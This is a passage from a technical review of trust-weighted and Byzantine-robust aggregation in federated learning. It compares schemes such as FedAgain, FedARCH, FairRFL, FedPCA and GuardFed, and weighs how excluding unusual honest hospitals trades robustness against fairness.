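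The pattern differs in the breast cancer data, where Northeast holds only 28.6% of the records. The same four rules therefore lost 2.6 to 6.2 points when it was absent and 3.6 to 8.7 when it attacked. Malkani recommends centred clipping with equal votes as the best overall compromise, but here it lost the most of the four rules when Northeast attacked.

### What excluding an honest hospital costs

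The controls also measure the harm from a false positive, because a server that wrongly gives an honest hospital zero weight in every round trains the same model as a federation without that hospital. The last column of the table applies the break-even formula from the previous section, $c/(c+g)$, to Malkani's figures for plain averaging with equal votes.

| Hospital | Cost of excluding it if honest, $c$ | Gain from excluding it if it attacks, $g$ | Break-even probability |
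|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart) | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
| Hungary (heart) | 12.8 | 3.0 | 81% |
| Northeast (breast cancer) | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |
| Centre 0 (skin) | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |

On the heart and skin data, the server should exclude these large hospitals only if they are more likely than not to be attacking. That would take strong evidence, since hospitals in a federation usually know one another. The people Kuo and colleagues interviewed named legal contracts and a central coordinator as ways to establish trust.

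These losses are only for the remaining hospitals' patients. The loss can be far larger for the excluded hospital's own patients, because the model never learns from people like them. In Malkani's controls, it reached 34.4 points for Hungary, 14.9 for Europe and 42.0 for one of the skin centres, depending on the rule.

### Which hospitals lose influence?

When each hospital had an equal vote, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were far from the others, whatever their size. On the heart data, the hospital with the least influence was Switzerland, the smallest, which got 49% to 66% of an equal share of the influence. Even 49% of an equal share is about 12% of the total influence, twice Switzerland's share of the data.

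On the other two datasets, these rules mostly discounted larger hospitals. Under the median, skin centre 0 had about 8% of the influence despite holding 53.4% of the images, while the smallest centre, with 1.9% of the images, had about a quarter. The smallest centre's accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median, so a robust rule can help a small hospital at the expense of the rest. Krum shifted influence the most. On the breast cancer data, it gave Canada, with 40 training patients, about 73% of the influence, and the C-index fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

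The next table shows the result at the worst-served hospital when nobody attacks and the server guards against one attacker.

| Rule | Heart | Breast cancer | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal votes | 66.6 | 64.3 | 43.8 |
| Median, equal votes | 69.8 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal votes | 70.7 | 64.3 | 43.5 |
| Krum | too few clients | 51.1 | 17.7 |
| Plain average, weighted by data | 63.0 | 63.3 | 48.8 |
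| Median, weighted by data | 58.8 | 67.0 | 33.5 |

The median with equal votes raised the result at the worst-served heart hospital by 3.2 points and lowered it at the worst-served skin centre by 6.7. So a federation can't tell in advance whether a robust rule will help or hurt its worst-served member. Centred clipping is the safest choice in this table because it never lowered the worst-served hospital's result by more than 0.3 points compared with plain averaging with equal votes.

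On the skin data, an attack lowered the worst-served honest centre from 45.5% to 38.5% under plain averaging, taking the mean over all six possible attackers. Under the median, the centre was at 39.0% without an attack and 39.2% with one. The median therefore prevented the attack's damage, but left the centre hardly better off than it was under plain averaging with an attack. Centred clipping kept it at 45%.

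A defence can also make a subtle attack worse. In one attack on the heart data, the malicious hospital sent updates one standard deviation away from the honest average. The worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points with plain averaging and 9.5 points with the median as the defence.

The hospital-level figures are less certain than the averages. Switzerland has only 16 test patients, so each one changes accuracy by six points, and the breast cancer test data contain 32 deaths in total. The six skin centres are not separate hospitals. *Learning to Refer* (2026), which uses the same split, warns that the split follows the source of the images and how they were taken. *FedDAG* (2025) lists four of the six centres as parts of a single collection, HAM. Centre 0 is too large to be one of those four, so it may look atypical partly because the other votes come mostly from related sources.

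### Does this apply to explicit trust scores?

None of Malkani's rules computes a trust score or tracks clients' reputations, so the audit does not test trust weighting directly. The audit's findings on the harm of excluding clients still apply best to it, because that harm depends only on whose data the model loses, not on the formula that rejected them.

Any score that falls with distance probably also discounts atypical hospitals. Malkani found that, on all three datasets, hospitals with more distant updates tended to have less influence, with rank correlations between −0.49 and −1.00. Each correlation covers only four or six hospitals, so the exact values mean little.

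The limits on client numbers apply to scores that compare clients with one another, but not to FLTrust. FLTrust needs a root dataset instead, and *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes this requirement as not always realistic for regulated institutions.

How much the largest hospital dominates depends on where dataset size enters the calculation. FLARE multiplies reputation by the number of examples only after scoring the clients, so the largest hospital can't determine the result by itself as it does with a weighted median. It can still have the most weight despite a lower reputation. If skin centre 0 had a reputation of 0.5 and every other centre had 1, centre 0 would keep 36% of the weight and the next largest would have 23%.

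### FedAgain: trust falls with distance

Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, designed a trust score for hospitals that identify kidney stones from endoscope images. An earlier version set a client's trust to $1/(r \cdot d)$, apart from a small constant. Here $d$ is the distance between the client's trained model and the global model, and $r$ is an error signal that measures how unusual the client's images look to a neural network. The current version replaces $r$ with $E$, the global model's loss on the client's own validation images, which the client computes and reports:

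$$T_k = \frac{1}{E_k \, d_k + 0.001}.$$

The server divides each client's trust score by the sum of all the scores to get its aggregation weight. An honest hospital whose model moves twice as far as the others' gets half as much weight as each of them. If its loss is also twice as high, it gets a quarter as much. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues state that a client earns more trust when its data represent the global population, so the score penalises hospitals with unusual patients by design.

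Suppose six hospitals take part, and five of them have a loss of 0.5 and a distance of 1. The table shows the sixth hospital's weight.

| Sixth hospital | Loss | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the others | 0.5 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Honest, model moves twice as far | 0.5 | 2 | 9.1% |
| Honest, twice as far and twice the loss | 1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Returns the global model unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 99% |
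| Attacker that reports a loss of zero | 0 | 2 | 99% |

The last two rows show a serious weakness. If a free-rider did no training, the global model would barely change, and an attacker could take over the model by lying about its loss. The score may also favour small hospitals over large ones. Each client makes one pass over its data per round, so a hospital with more images takes more training steps, and its model will usually move further from the global model.

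The experiments used 5 to 20 simulated clients and ten training rounds, and some clients' images were degraded by noise, blur or poor contrast. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten clients, averaged over seven sets of kidney stone images.

| Setting | Plain average | Median | FedAgain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of clients degraded, similar data | 69.6 | 74.7 | 72.7 |
| 40% degraded more severely, similar data | 68.1 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
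| 30% degraded, each client mostly holds two classes | 75.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| 30% degraded, Dirichlet parameter 0.5 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 71.8 |

FedAgain beat plain averaging in three of the four settings, but the median beat FedAgain in the same three. Reyes-Amezcua's team argue that the median requires knowing the number of malicious clients, but the coordinate-wise median does not use that number. In the last two settings, the differences between methods are small compared with the variation across image sets, which was 7 to 15 points.

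The study does not measure the effect on atypical hospitals. It reports no results for individual clients, and although the three image collections came from different cameras, the clients in each run seem to share images from one source. The degraded clients represent honest hospitals with old endoscopes or bad lighting, and the score is designed to lower their weight. But the researchers tested the models only on clean images, so the results don't show how well the models would work for those hospitals' own patients.

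### FedARCH: reputation among honest institutions

Ghanta, Boyapati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing privacy-preserving brain tumor classification with adaptive reputation-aware federated learning* that a small federation should not reject any member, because each holds data the others need. They therefore designed their system, FedARCH, to weight institutions without excluding any. They assume that every institution is honest and try to limit the influence of those that perform badly.

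All institutions hold the same validation images. In each round, every institution tests its neighbour's model on them and sends the resulting score $P_k$ to the server. The server updates the neighbour's reputation and divides it by the total to get its weight:

$$R_k \leftarrow \beta\left(\alpha R_k + (1-\alpha) P_k\right).$$

This is an exponential moving average with an extra factor β that makes old scores fade faster. If validation scores stay constant, each institution's weight becomes proportional to its score, so the penalty for a low score is mild. Suppose nine institutions score 98% and a tenth, with unusual patients, scores 80%. The tenth's weight settles at 8.3%, compared with 10% under equal weighting. Under FedAgain, the same institution could lose half its weight or more.

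The server also notifies every institution that scores below the round's average. Unless all scores are equal, at least one institution gets this notice in every round, however well they all do. Each score comes from a single neighbour, so a careless or hostile one could damage an honest hospital's reputation.

Ghanta and colleagues divided 5,712 brain scans from a public collection among ten simulated institutions and added noise to the images of one to five of them. When five institutions had the strongest noise, FedARCH reached 94% accuracy and standard federated learning about 33%. Over 15 combinations of noise level and number of noisy institutions, FedARCH averaged 97.9% and standard federated learning 77.9%.

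This is good evidence that the scheme copes with bad images, but it doesn't show how the scheme treats unusual hospitals. Ghanta's team say an institution might score badly because its patients are different, for example if it has more severe cases, but they tested only noise. They report no results for individual institutions and leave tests on data from several real institutions to future work. *Trust Aware Federated Learning for Secure Bone Healing Stage Interpretation in e-Health* (2026) has a similar gap. Its trust scheme raised accuracy from 67.4% to 75.1% while excluding about two clients per round, but the differences between clients were artificial.

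### A reputation scheme with results for each site

Seidi, Roy and Das (2025), in *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare*, did publish separate results for each client. They trained a survival model on breast cancer records from ten US states and treated each state as a client. The clients rate one another by comparing the C-index with and without a peer's update. If client $j$ finds that client $k$'s update changes the C-index by $m_{jk}$, client $i$ revises its opinion of $k$ by

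$$R_{ik} \leftarrow R_{ik} + \alpha \sum_j R_{ij}\, m_{jk},$$

so ratings from peers that client $i$ trusts count for more. The server also groups similar clients and trains one model per group.

Encouragingly, every state did better than under plain averaging, with gains from 0.06 points in Utah to 3.2 in Kentucky. However, Seidi and colleagues don't report the states' reputations, so it is unclear whether any atypical state lost influence. Grouping similar clients may also have produced much of the gain.

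The reputation formula can still penalise an unusual client. Suppose a client's updates lower the C-index by 0.01 for each of nine peers whose own reputations stay at 1. Its reputation would fall from 1 to zero in about 110 rounds at α = 0.1 and about 22 at α = 0.5. Seidi and colleagues warn that high values of α risk over-penalising clients with only minor fluctuations.

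## Does trust weighting make results fairer across institutions?

Trust weighting can raise a model's average accuracy and still leave one hospital's patients worse off. Whether that is fair depends on the meaning of the word, and researchers use it in several ways. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on the subject. Three of the meanings they found matter most here:

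- Performance equity means that the model works about equally well for every client. Researchers measure it by the variance of accuracy across clients or by the accuracy at the worst-served client.
- Contribution fairness means that clients get rewards in proportion to what they add. The reward may be money or a better copy of the model.
- Demographic fairness means that the model treats groups of people alike, whichever institution they use. One test, equal opportunity, takes the people who would repay a loan and compares the share that the model approves in each group.

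### Four hospitals

Suppose four hospitals, each with 1,000 patients, train a model together because none has enough records to train a good one alone. Hospitals A, B and C have similar patients, and D's are different. With equal weights, the model is right for 85% of patients at each of A, B and C and 75% at D. Each percentage point of weight moved to D raises accuracy there by 0.2 points and lowers it by 0.2 points at each of the others. An ethnic minority makes up 80% of patients at D and 10% at each of the others, and within each hospital the model is equally accurate for minority patients and everyone else.

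A trust rule gives A, B and C a score of 1 and D a score of one third, so D's weight is 10%. The table compares this with equal weights and with a rule that gives more weight to clients on which the model performs poorly. Results are accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | D's weight | A, B and C | D | Average | Minority patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 85 | 75 | 82.5 | 77.7 | 84.3 |
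| Trust rule | 10% | 88 | 72 | 84 | 76.4 | 86.9 |
| Rule favouring badly served clients | 50% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The trust rule raises the average by 1.5 points, but it widens the gap between the hospitals from 10 points to 16 and the gap between the ethnic groups from 6.6 to 10.5. The rule favouring badly served clients closes both gaps, but every hospital except D loses five points.

Contribution fairness gives a different answer again, which depends on how the federation measures contribution. If D left and the others kept equal weights, average accuracy over all four hospitals would rise from 82.5% to 85%, so D contributes −2.5 points to the average. A contributes +0.8. If contribution instead means accuracy at the worst-served hospital, D adds 5 points and A subtracts 1.7. D would therefore earn the smallest reward under the first measure and the largest under the second.

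Performance equity doesn't guarantee demographic fairness either. If a model is right for 82% of a hospital's majority patients and 62% of a minority that makes up a tenth of its patients, its overall accuracy is 80%. Every hospital could report 80% accuracy even though the model was much less accurate for minority patients at all of them.

Taik and colleagues describe a similar conflict among banks that train a shared fraud detector. Each bank wants good results for itself, its customers need equal treatment, and rewarding banks for their contributions may penalise those that serve minority populations.

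### When weighting protects the other institutions

The table assumes that D sends an honest update, but a hospital that the shared model serves badly has a motive to cheat. Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FairRFL*, studied such clients, which they call selfish. A selfish client does not want to damage the model. It wants the model to suit its own data. If $k$ clients have equal weights, $\Delta_s$ is the selfish client's honest update and $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the others' updates, it sends

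$$\hat\Delta_s = \bar\Delta + \varphi k\,(\Delta_s - \bar\Delta),$$

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the client chooses. After the server averages all the updates, the result is $(1-\varphi)\bar\Delta + \varphi\Delta_s$, so φ is the client's real share of the combined update. At $\varphi = 1/k$ the client is honest. If hospital D chose φ = 0.7, its accuracy would rise to 84% and accuracy at the other three would fall to 76%.

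The client can't see the combined update $\bar\Delta$, so it estimates it from the changes in the global model over earlier rounds. In the experiments, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true update.

Augello's team simulated 50 clients, each holding data from two classes, using CIFAR-10 and WISDM-W, a dataset of movement recordings. A single selfish client could raise accuracy on its own data by up to 39% and more than quadruple the variance in accuracy between clients. When 15 clients were selfish, they worked against one another and did worse than if they had been honest. Without a defence, accuracy fell as low as 18.9%.

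FairRFL detects selfish updates by their length, because a selfish update has to be unusually long. The server flags an update if its length exceeds the median length by more than 2.5 times a robust estimate of the spread. It then mixes the flagged update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates until the result has the median length. The server does not exclude the client, because the client's data are still useful.

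In a worked example with five clients, the selfish client should have sent (0.40, 0.90) but sent (1.39, 1.47). The server recovers (0.52, 0.96), 0.13 from the honest update. Capping the update at the median length would give (0.75, 0.80), which is 0.37 away, because capping doesn't correct the direction.

Wrongly flagging an honest client does less harm under this rule than under exclusion. If an honest clinic had sent (1.39, 1.47), the combined update would still include 45% of its update, mixed with 55% of the median. The defence found every selfish client on both datasets but also flagged some honest ones. Accuracy stayed similar for selfish and normal clients.

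Recovering the updates was not enough to even out accuracy between clients, so FairRFL also gives more weight to clients with high losses. The formula for this differs between the text and the printed algorithm, with one using the ratio of a client's loss to the median loss and the other using the inverse. The tests don't show what happens to a single atypical hospital, because every simulated client held two classes and all were about equally unusual.

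Robust rules can also protect groups of people from targeted attacks. In an experiment in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair*, one client in ten tried to lower a census model's accuracy for women. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 81.6%, but the accuracy gap the attacker targeted widened by 53 points. Under Krum and the trimmed mean, the gap changed by less than two points. On CIFAR-10, the same rules held the increase to about six points instead of 85, though overall accuracy still dropped from about 92% to 63%. All clients in these tests had IID data, so the robust rules had no unusual honest clients to discard.

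### Why fair and robust weighting pull apart

Methods for performance equity usually give more weight to clients with high losses, because a high loss suggests that the model serves them badly. Many robust methods give those clients less weight, because a high loss may also mean that their data are bad. Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, build on a formula that can do either. Written for the losses $\ell_k$ of $N$ clients, it replaces the average loss with

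$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} e^{t\,\ell_k}\right).$$

Training on this loss weights each client's gradient in proportion to $e^{t\ell_k}$. Suppose hospitals A, B and C each have a loss of 0.3 and D has a loss of 0.9. D's weight is 53% at $t = 2$, 25% at $t = 0$ and 9% at $t = -2$. A positive $t$ therefore favours the hospital that the model serves badly, while a negative $t$ limits that hospital's influence in case its data are bad. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no setting gives the best fairness and the best robustness at once.

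Their formula uses only one piece of evidence about each client, and a server with more evidence might do better. Ditto avoids part of the conflict by training a personal model for each client, but some federations need one shared model.

### FedPCA: rare data or wrong labels?

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, looked for evidence that distinguishes clients with rare data from clients with wrong labels. Both have high losses, because the model has seen too little rare data to learn it well and because wrong labels contradict what it has learned from other clients. On brain scans, they found that a fair method raised the weight of both kinds of client, and that adding a robust method lowered the weight of both.

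They compare the model to a student who doubts a teacher's answer. A low mark alone is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but a low mark on a problem the student can normally solve suggests that it is. The server should therefore suspect a client only if its loss is high on data the model seems able to handle.

To estimate this ability without using labels, each client runs its images through the current model and measures how well the model separates them into classes. The model turns each image into a list of features, which fall into $C$ clusters, one per class. If cluster $j$ contains $n_{k,j}$ of client $k$'s images and has its centre at $\mu_{k,j}$, and $\mu_k$ is the average of all the client's features, the dispersion score is

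$$S_k = \log\frac{\sum_{j} n_{k,j}\,\lVert \mu_k - \mu_{k,j}\rVert^2}{C-1}.$$

High dispersion means that the clusters lie far apart, which usually goes with few errors. A client with common data should have a low loss and high dispersion, and one with rare data a high loss and low dispersion. A client with wrong labels has a high loss but not correspondingly low dispersion.

In each round, the server sorts the clients into three groups by fitting a Gaussian mixture to their losses and dispersion scores. It draws a line between the centres of two groups and treats the third as mislabelled if its centre lies above and to the right of that line. Wu and colleagues tried two ways to handle the mislabelled group. One drops its data, and the other keeps only the images that the model classifies confidently and replaces their labels with the model's predictions.

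The aggregation weight is then proportional to

$$n_k\, r_k\, e^{-q S_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of images the client trains on, $r_k$ is 1 for trusted clients and lower for mislabelled ones, and $q$ sets how strongly the server favours clients with low dispersion. Clients with rare data therefore get more weight per image, and mislabelled clients get little or none.

Wu's team tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, and on brain scans and skin lesion images with 20 clients each. They created rare data by adding noise to the images of 10% to 20% of clients, and wrong labels by flipping labels at some of the others. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent on clean or noisy test images, whichever was lower. Every label was flipped at the mislabelled clients, which made up 20% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the medical images. FedISM is designed for fairness and FedNoRo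 for robustness. H-nobs is designed for both, and the researchers gave it the true number of mislabelled clients.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Brain scans | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.0 | 74.4 | 37.8 |
| FedISM | 69.1 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| FedISM with FedNoRo | 76.5 | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| H-nobs | 74.6 | 77.5 | 47.4 |
| FedPCA, dropping mislabelled data | 79.8 | 80.2 | 54.4 |

FedPCA did best on all three datasets and had the highest average accuracy, so fairness didn't reduce accuracy here, unlike in the four-hospital example. Adding a robust method to FedISM helped on CIFAR-10 but lowered the worst result on both medical datasets, where the combination did worse than plain FedAvg.

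The filter for mislabelled clients seems to be the most useful part of FedPCA. When Wu and colleagues added it to four existing fair methods, the worst result rose by 8 to 16 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2 to 7 on brain scans. FedISM with the filter reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10, higher than FedPCA itself. Removing FedPCA's extra weight for rare data lowered results by 12 points on CIFAR-10 but by only about one point on brain scans.

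The tests are easier than a real federation in several ways. The four or five clients with rare data all had the same kind of noise, so they could form their own group, which a lone children's hospital could not do. No client had both rare data and wrong labels. With only four or six hospitals, a mixture of three groups would have very few data points to fit.

Like FedLAW, FedPCA relies on figures that clients report themselves. Every setting in the main comparison included clients with mislabelled data, so the results don't show how often the server would pick out an honest group when all the labels are correct.

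The weight formula can also penalise large clients. Because $S_k$ is the logarithm of a sum over all images, $e^{-qS_k}$ shrinks as a client's dataset grows. For clients whose images are equally well separated, the full weight is proportional to $n_k^{1-q}$. At $q = 1$, the setting for brain scans, dataset size cancels out. At $q = 3$, the setting for CIFAR-10, a client with twice as many images gets a quarter of the weight. Simulations with clients of similar size would hardly show this effect, but it would matter in a federation where one hospital holds half the data.

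### GuardFed: adding demographic fairness to the trust score

A trust rule can also widen gaps between groups of people. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLTrust did so even when no client was malicious. On the Adult census income dataset, the equal opportunity gap between women and men was 5.5 points under plain FedAvg and 24.8 under FLTrust, although the two models were about equally accurate.

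GuardFed keeps FLTrust's cosine similarity and adds a penalty for unequal treatment. The server tests each client's model on its own data and measures the gap in equal opportunity, $F_k$, which runs from 0 to 1. The trust score is

$$s_k = \max\left(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\right)\, e^{-\tau F_k},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the server's own update and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The server averages the updates whose scores exceed a threshold and discards the rest. With τ = 5 and a cosine of 0.5, a client with a gap of 0.05 scores 0.39, and one with a gap of 0.4 scores 0.07. If the threshold were 0.1, the server would exclude the second client.

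Li's team also changed how the server computes its update. It weights each training record by $P(a)P(y)/P(a,y)$, where $a$ is the person's group and $y$ the outcome. If half the records are for women, a quarter are for people with high incomes, and 5% are for women with high incomes, each record in that last group gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.05 = 2.5. In the weighted data, income no longer depends on sex.

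The researchers simulated 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round and 20% malicious. The attackers swapped the recorded sex of the people in their data and sent updates meant to lower accuracy. The table gives results on Adult with heterogeneous clients, with gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Gap, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
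| FedAvg | 82.2 | 5.5 | 78.2 | not meaningful |
| Median | 81.5 | 6.5 | 82.0 | 6.5 |
| FLTrust | 82.0 | 24.8 | 82.2 | 26.7 |
| GuardFed | 82.1 | 3.3 | 82.5 | 0.6 |

Li and colleagues disregard the gap when accuracy on Adult is below 80%, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer looks fair. GuardFed had the smallest gap in the table with or without an attack. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, its gap without an attack was 4.7 points, compared with 15.2 for FedAvg and 20.0 for FLTrust.

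The data requirement is heavier than FLTrust's. The server held 1% of the original training records, including each person's sex or race and the true outcome. It generated four times as many synthetic records with a Gaussian copula, which models the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns.

For a federation with 50,000 records, the server would need 500 real ones. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about ten of those records, and if a fifth of the ten had a positive outcome, the server would estimate equal opportunity for that group from two people. The synthetic records can't fix this because they only reproduce patterns in the real ones. More server data did help in the tests, though. Under attack, raising the server's total from 4% to 10% of the dataset cut the gap from about seven points to one.

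GuardFed protects groups of people, not institutions, so it can still harm an atypical hospital. An honest clinic that treats mostly men may send a model that works less well for women, and the server may exclude the clinic as a result. Li's team don't report accuracy by client. They call data split with a Dirichlet parameter of 5 highly heterogeneous, but other researchers treat values near that as mild, so no client in their tests was very unusual. The method handles only group attributes with two values, and the team tested it only on tables of records, not images.

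### Reputation as payment

In the schemes above, a client with a low score has less influence over the model. Some schemes also reduce what the client gets back. Taik and colleagues trace this idea to work on collaborative fairness from around 2020, such as a system by Lyu, Xu and Wang that gave a degraded model to clients judged to be low contributors. The aim was to deter free-riders.

*BCFL-DAI-PUB* (Ramachandra and Vaithiyanathan, 2026) describes a scheme in which lenders train a model to predict loan defaults and record every update on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single lender controls. Each lender tests every other lender's model on its own customers and grades it for accuracy and privacy. The privacy grade measures how well an outsider could guess whether a given person's record was in the training data.

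These grades help determine reputation and contribution scores. The rewards are money, a correction that keeps a lender's training consistent with the others', and an adjustment to the noise that protects its customers' privacy. Reputation also affects a lender's weight in the combined model.

Ramachandra and Vaithiyanathan report an AUC of 0.91, against 0.86 for an earlier reputation-based blockchain scheme, and say their system recovers from an attack 1.82 times as fast. The AUC may be inflated because they balanced the data before the experiments by raising the number of defaulters from 24,825 to 282,686. About nine in ten defaulters in the data are therefore copies or synthetic records.

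Like the peer ratings that Seidi's team used, these grades can penalise an unusual client. If three banks lend to salaried workers and a fourth lends to farmers, the fourth could lose influence and money because its borrowers are different.

Taik and colleagues object to reputation payments for this reason. They argue that clients with noisy or under-represented data get less because their data differ from the majority's, not because they acted in bad faith, and they warn of "the punishment of honest but nonconforming clients". If the penalty is a worse model, it falls on the hospital's patients or the bank's customers, who had no say in the scheme. Taik and colleagues add that designers of robust methods often admit the risk of false positives and try to correct them, whereas designers of contribution schemes tend to treat the penalty as deserved. Only one of the 26 papers on collaborative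 fairness that they reviewed included experiments on data relevant to its stated use.

Supporters of contribution fairness reasonably reply that training costs money and institutions in the same market compete. If a free-rider gets the same model as a bank that supplied half the data, the bank has little reason to stay. Its departure would hurt the small members too. In Malkani's skin lesion data, losing the largest centre lowered results at the others. Taik and colleagues accept that rewards for contribution can seem reasonable among companies of similar power. Their objection is strongest where some members have fewer resources or serve populations that the others don't.

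A federation can partly answer the objection by rewarding members with money and giving them all the same model, so that a low score doesn't directly affect patients. It can also credit members for what they add for people no other member covers, which would make D the most valuable member in the four-hospital example instead of the least.

Neither change helps if the contribution score comes from the same comparison with the majority as the trust score, because one false positive would cut both a hospital's influence and its income. Under the trust rule, D already has the lowest accuracy, at 72%. If it also earned the least, it would have more reason to leave, and the shared model would then be right for only 70% of patients like D's. If it stayed, it would have more reason to inflate its updates, as FairRFL's selfish clients do.

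## How can false positives be reduced without letting attackers in?

A server that receives only updates can't always tell an unusual honest hospital from an attacker, but it can make such mistakes rarer or less harmful. It can make honest updates more alike before scoring them, use better evidence to score them, let each site keep its own model, or respond less severely to a low score. Each remedy also gives attackers somewhat more opportunity to do harm.

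### Averaging out chance differences

Honest updates differ partly by chance, because each client trains on a random batch of its records. Client momentum reduces this part. Instead of its latest gradient $g_k$, each client sends a running average:

$$m_k \leftarrow \beta\,m_k + (1-\beta)\,g_k .$$

If the noise in different rounds is independent, its variance falls to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of the original. At $\beta = 0.9$ that is one nineteenth.

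Momentum also helps expose attacks that build up over many rounds. In each round, the attackers add a small push in the same direction, which is hard to see among the noise. Averaging over rounds shrinks the noise but not the push, so the push becomes easier to detect. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that any rule that ignores past rounds keeps some error under such attacks, however long training lasts.

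Momentum helps much less when a clinic's patients always differ from those at other clinics. Ergisi and colleagues tested the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients out of ten. With IID data, momentum raised accuracy under median aggregation from 58% to 81%. With very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), accuracy rose only from 12% to 16%.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) points out that, with momentum, a client's past misbehaviour can still affect its updates after it turns honest. At $\beta = 0.9$, a hospital that repairs a faulty scanner would still draw 35% of its running average from the faulty period ten rounds later. If an attacker takes over a hospital's computer for a few rounds, its updates also stay in the average after it loses control. Karimireddy's team also assume that the same clients are malicious throughout. If the malicious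 clients can change every round, the lower bound applies to every method, so momentum suits registered hospitals better than anonymous phones.

### Bucketing with six clients and with four

Karimireddy and colleagues designed bucketing to reduce lasting differences between honest clients too. It averages random groups of updates before applying a robust rule. Groups of two halve the expected squared distance between honest inputs to the rule, but one attacker spoils a whole group, so the share of bad inputs can double.

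Suppose clinics A, B, C and D each send 0 for one parameter, and clinic E, which has unusual patients, sends 10. The average of these honest values is 2. An attacker, client F, sends 100. If the server pairs A with F, B with E and C with D, the group averages are 50, 5 and 0, and their median is 5. Sending a larger number would not change the median, because F affects only one of the three groups.

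There are 15 ways to pair the six clients. The median is 5 in 12 of them and 0 in the three where E shares a group with F, so it averages 4. The median of the six original values is 0, so E has no effect on it. Bucketing therefore gives E some influence, but F controls how much, because if F sends −100 instead, the median is 0 in every pairing.

With only A, B, E and F, there are two groups, and F always corrupts one of them. The median of two numbers is their average, so under any pairing the server gets 27.5, the plain average of the four updates, and the grouping gives no protection. Six clients also leave little margin, because two attackers would land in different groups in 12 of the 15 possible pairings, corrupting two of the three groups.

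Bucketing helps more when several clinics are unusual. If three clinics send 0 and two send 5, the honest average is again 2, and an attacker can pull the plain median down to 0. With bucketing, an attacker who sends extreme values can move the result only to 1 or 3 on average.

In a test with 20 honest clients and uneven MNIST data, grouping clients in pairs raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% and Krum's from 89.9% to 93.3%. Under the mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy an honest one, the median rose from 64% to 79% and Krum from 37% to 53%. Plain averaging still did better in both tests.

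### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids random groups. In *Fixing by Mixing*, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. The server must choose $f$, the number of attackers to allow for, and compare every pair of updates, which takes little computation for a few hospitals.

With $f = 1$, mixing replaces each of the six clients' updates with an average of five updates, as the table shows. A to D still send 0, and E still sends 10.

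| What F sends | Honest average | Median alone | Bucketing, average over pairings | Mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (F is honest) | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| −5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When F is far away, mixing recovers the exact honest average, because all the honest clients include E in their averages and leave F out. An attacker that stays closer to the majority than E takes E's place in those averages. E also loses its influence when F is honest and similar to the majority, so none of these methods protects a lone clinic like E when nobody attacks.

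The guarantee is also weak for small federations. Mixing turns a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ into one with a coefficient of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. This bound is $0.42(\kappa+1)$ with one attacker among 20 clients, but $1.6(\kappa+1)$ with one among six, which is always larger than the original $\kappa$.

The next table gives the worst accuracy over five attacks on MNIST, in per cent, for 17 clients with very uneven data and four attackers.

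| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing clearly beat bucketing here, though plain averaging reached 98% when there was no attack. Each figure is the best accuracy during training, so the final models may have been less accurate. However, in the PRODIGY test on CIFAR-10, mixing did not protect the older rules from the A Little Is Enough attack when three of ten clients were malicious.

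### Scoring each class separately

A server with trusted data can look for what an unusual client adds. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, test each client's model on every class in a small validation set and give more credit for progress on classes that the clients' models handle badly. With their settings, the score of client $k$ is

$$S_k = \sum_c \left[\max\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar L_c}{\bar L}\right)^{q}\right)\cdot \frac{3\,(\bar L_c - L_{k,c})}{M_c} + 9\right].$$

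$L_{k,c}$ is the loss of client $k$'s model on class $c$, $\bar L_c$ is the clients' average loss on that class, and $\bar L$ is the average over all classes. $M_c$ is the typical gap between a client's loss and $\bar L_c$. The exponent $q$ starts at 3, and the server adjusts it each round. The constant 9 ensures that a client with average results gets a reasonable score.

Suppose clinics A, B and C know a common condition well, and clinic D has seen more cases of a rare one.

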